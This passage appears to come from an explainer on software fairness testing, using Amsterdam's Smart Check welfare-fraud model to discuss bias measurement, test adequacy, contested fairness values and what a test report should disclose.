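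The correction widened other gaps that the city's measure did not capture. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, shown in the last row of the table, grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that gap grew too. The city had not looked at whether applicants had children.

### What the live pilot showed

The city used the corrected model on real applications in 2023, from April to August by its own account and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

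The accounts of the pilot disagree about how well the model worked. According to a project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appears to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis is inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the main change was an increase in investigations, which uncovered problems at nearly the same rate as before. Its account of the bias is better supported, because its journalists had totals for each group from the pilot, while the city's overview contains no figures. The journalists report that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. This makes it harder to tell which account of the model's effectiveness is right.

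Part of the poor performance probably came from the threshold for a flag, a risk score of 0.56, being too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the past cases in the training data were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of wrong flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction. The correction may have gone too far, the applicants may have changed, or the reversal may be partly due to chance.

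As a rough calculation, suppose half of the 1,582 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 13% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be about 16%. The gap would be nearly three percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 6 points. On these assumptions, the pilot could neither establish a bias against women nor rule out a serious one. The journalists' finding of a new bias and the city's "inconclusive" analysis could therefore both be consistent with the same data.

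In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. No test can provide that certainty. Even if there were no true gap, the city would have needed about 2,150 women and 2,150 men, nearly three times the size of the pilot, for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a three-point tolerance. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which might have supplied enough applicants but would also have exposed them to a model that might treat them unfairly.

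The city then went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that returning to them was also a decision. A failed test is a reason not to release a model, but it doesn't show that the alternative is fairer.

### How much testing is enough

The city's tests could not reveal the problem with parents because nobody had included parents as a group. This is a failure of test adequacy, which is whether a set of tests is sufficient for its purpose. In ordinary software testing, a common measure of adequacy is code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests run. Testers can use low coverage to find the parts of a program that still need tests.

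Fairness testing has no accepted equivalent of code coverage. The small loan model in the section on test generators gives men two extra points. Testing it with one approved man and one refused woman would run every branch of the program, so code coverage would be 100% even though the tester had not compared a man and a woman with the same application.

Researchers have other measures of test adequacy for neural networks, such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. Chen and colleagues found no evidence that these measures indicate how well a set of tests detects fairness bugs. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* lists assessing test adequacy as one of the steps of fairness testing, but there is no established method for doing it.

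Recent studies have not yet filled the gap. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that varied model settings and label bias and found only weak correlations between test adequacy and fairness measures. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) found that neuron coverage reflected how varied a set of tests was in 44 of 56 cases. It also examined "sample fairness", but used the term for an even balance of categories among the test cases, not for how a model treats people.

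Other researchers measure or plan the range of their test cases. Parziale and colleagues consider statement and branch coverage inapplicable to fairness, so they measure the linguistic diversity of their prompts instead. But prompts can vary widely in wording and still leave out a whole group. Srinivasan and Abdel use two older techniques to produce a definite list of cases to cover. Equivalence partitioning divides inputs into classes that the software should handle alike, and boundary-value analysis picks values at the edges of those classes, such as ages 17 and 18. However, Srinivasan and Abdel count a fault whenever the tone of two answers differs in a way it should not, so their detection rates do not measure what share of known faults the tests would find.

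A testing method can find more failures while covering a narrower range of situations. *FairTest* (2026), which shares its name with an older tool, tests groups of software agents that learn by trial and error in a simulation. In one setup, it found an average of 1,055 fairness failures, compared with 736 for a rival method with the same budget. But its failures came from a narrower range of situations, with a coverage score of 0.441 against the rival's 0.531. Because the agents were simulated, this result may not carry over to decisions about people.

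A bank could check how good its tests are by planting faults in copies of its loan system. It might make 20 copies, each with a different fault. One might deduct points from women over 60, and another might lose the employment records of people with two surnames. If the tests catch 14 of the 20 faults, the bank can use the six they missed to decide which test cases to add. Real faults may be subtler than planted ones, so catching all 20 would not prove that the tests are sufficient, but it would still be more informative than a count of test cases.

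### Whose idea of fairness the test contains

Whether a fairness test is adequate also depends on which people and harms the testers considered. In *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) argue that fairness measures and data sets come mainly from Western settings, and that testers treat them as universal. This is a vision paper, which proposes research directions and contains no new data.

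A team can check the claims about missing test data. Barcomb and colleagues give the example of speech and text models that misclassify dialects missing from the test data. A tester can list the dialects in a test set, collect recordings of the missing ones and compare the error rates. If the model makes far more errors on a missing dialect, the test it passed covered too few people. Barcomb and colleagues also object that testers often use the majority group's results as the standard for everyone else, which is easy to see in a test plan. They recommend data sets made for particular places, such as KorNAT, which covers Korean social values and common knowledge. These claims may not hold for every system, so each team has to check its own data.

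The paper's other claims are about whose values should take priority, which more data will not settle. For example, a fairness requirement might demand full transparency, while a community considers some of its knowledge its own and does not want it disclosed. The researchers argue that communities should be able to refuse the system entirely. They also criticise the low pay of data labellers and the environmental cost of training large models. These concerns are serious and partly factual, but they do not make a measured gap in approval rates inaccurate.

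Barcomb and colleagues argue that current fairness testing serves more to present particular values as universal than to achieve justice, but their paper does not demonstrate this. The formula for statistical parity does not specify any groups, so a community could apply it to caste, religion or any other division that matters there. But anyone who uses the formula to test for fairness assumes that equal rates are the right aim, and people may reasonably reject that.

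Such disagreements also occur within one city. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's criticism led the city to drop age and other variables from the model. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the intrusion was disproportionate. The city carried on, and the council had no power to refuse the system. An equal false positive share would not have answered the council's objection.

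### What a test of the model leaves out

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a 2019 paper by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues, raises an older objection that applies even when everyone agrees on the values. Engineers make a problem manageable by isolating a component and describing it by its inputs and outputs. Selbst and his colleagues argue that fairness belongs to the whole social system in which people use the component, so testing the model alone leaves out part of what a fairness test should measure. For instance, a risk score for defendants might meet a fairness definition, but what happens to the defendants also depends on how judges respond to the score.

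Smart Check was only the first stage in reviewing an application. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. The city's fairness measure counted wrong flags. Suppose the model wrongly flags 100 women and 100 men, and the first employee clears 80 of the men but only 50 of the women. By that measure the model treats the sexes equally, but 50 of the wrongly flagged women and only 20 of the men are investigated.

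Selbst and his colleagues also warn against assuming that a model that is fair in one setting will be fair in another. Amsterdam's model ran into this problem when it moved from past applications to new ones. They also warn against assuming that technology is the right solution. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, raised this concern when he asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

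Testers can accept much of this criticism and still defend limited tests. Amsterdam's first test found a strong bias before the model had affected any applicant, and its check on the caseworkers found one that was already affecting people. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Journalists found that the model was biased against women, parents and non-native speakers of Dutch, and the city eventually suspended it.

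Stating a test also lets critics check it. Because Amsterdam had named its measure and shared its code, the journalists could recalculate the results, try other measures and add parents to the groups compared. Testers can also address part of the objection about boundaries by measuring investigations and final decisions as well as flags, but whether a city should score welfare applicants at all remains a political decision.

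### What a test report should disclose

This defence works only if readers can tell what the test covered. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. It still contains the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry includes no measure, sample size or rate for any group, and no results from the pilot. Readers who relied on it would not learn that the live results had cast doubt on the claim.

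A useful test report should disclose:

- the fairness requirement, who chose it and why, and the results on the main measures they rejected
- the version of the model, its decision threshold, and how many times the team trained and tested it
- where the test cases came from, and how they differ from the people the system will serve
- who decided the correct answers, and how often two people judging the same case agreed
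- the size, rates and confidence interval for each group, and which groups and combinations the team did not test or correct
- whether the test covered the model's output, the staff's response or the final outcome, and how the existing process scored on the same measure
- any failed or undecided tests, and what the team changed after them
- which changes to the system or its users would require a new test.

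The fourth item matters because the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. The fifth would have shown that the correction targeted only nationality. It would also have addressed de Zwart's warning that the corrected model might still discriminate against migrant women.

Outsiders also need a way to repeat the test. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Its figures for the corrected model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall findings were the same. A team can avoid this by storing the code, the random seeds and a list of the records in each set. If privacy law prevents a team from sharing records, its staff can run an outsider's tests and return the totals, as Amsterdam did, but the outsider then has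 to trust those totals.

For the bank, a pass might read like this:

> Version 4.2 of the loan model met the bank's requirement for equal approval rates between women and men. The gap was 1 percentage point (90% confidence interval −2 to 4, tolerance 5) among 2,000 women and 2,000 men who completed applications in spring 2026. We tested one trained model. We did not test combinations of sex and ethnicity, or what loan officers did with the model's recommendations. This result no longer applies if the bank changes the model, the approval threshold or the application form.

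An applicants' group could read this statement and ask for the missing combinations, or argue that the bank should have compared only creditworthy applicants. It could do neither if the bank had written only that the model was fair.
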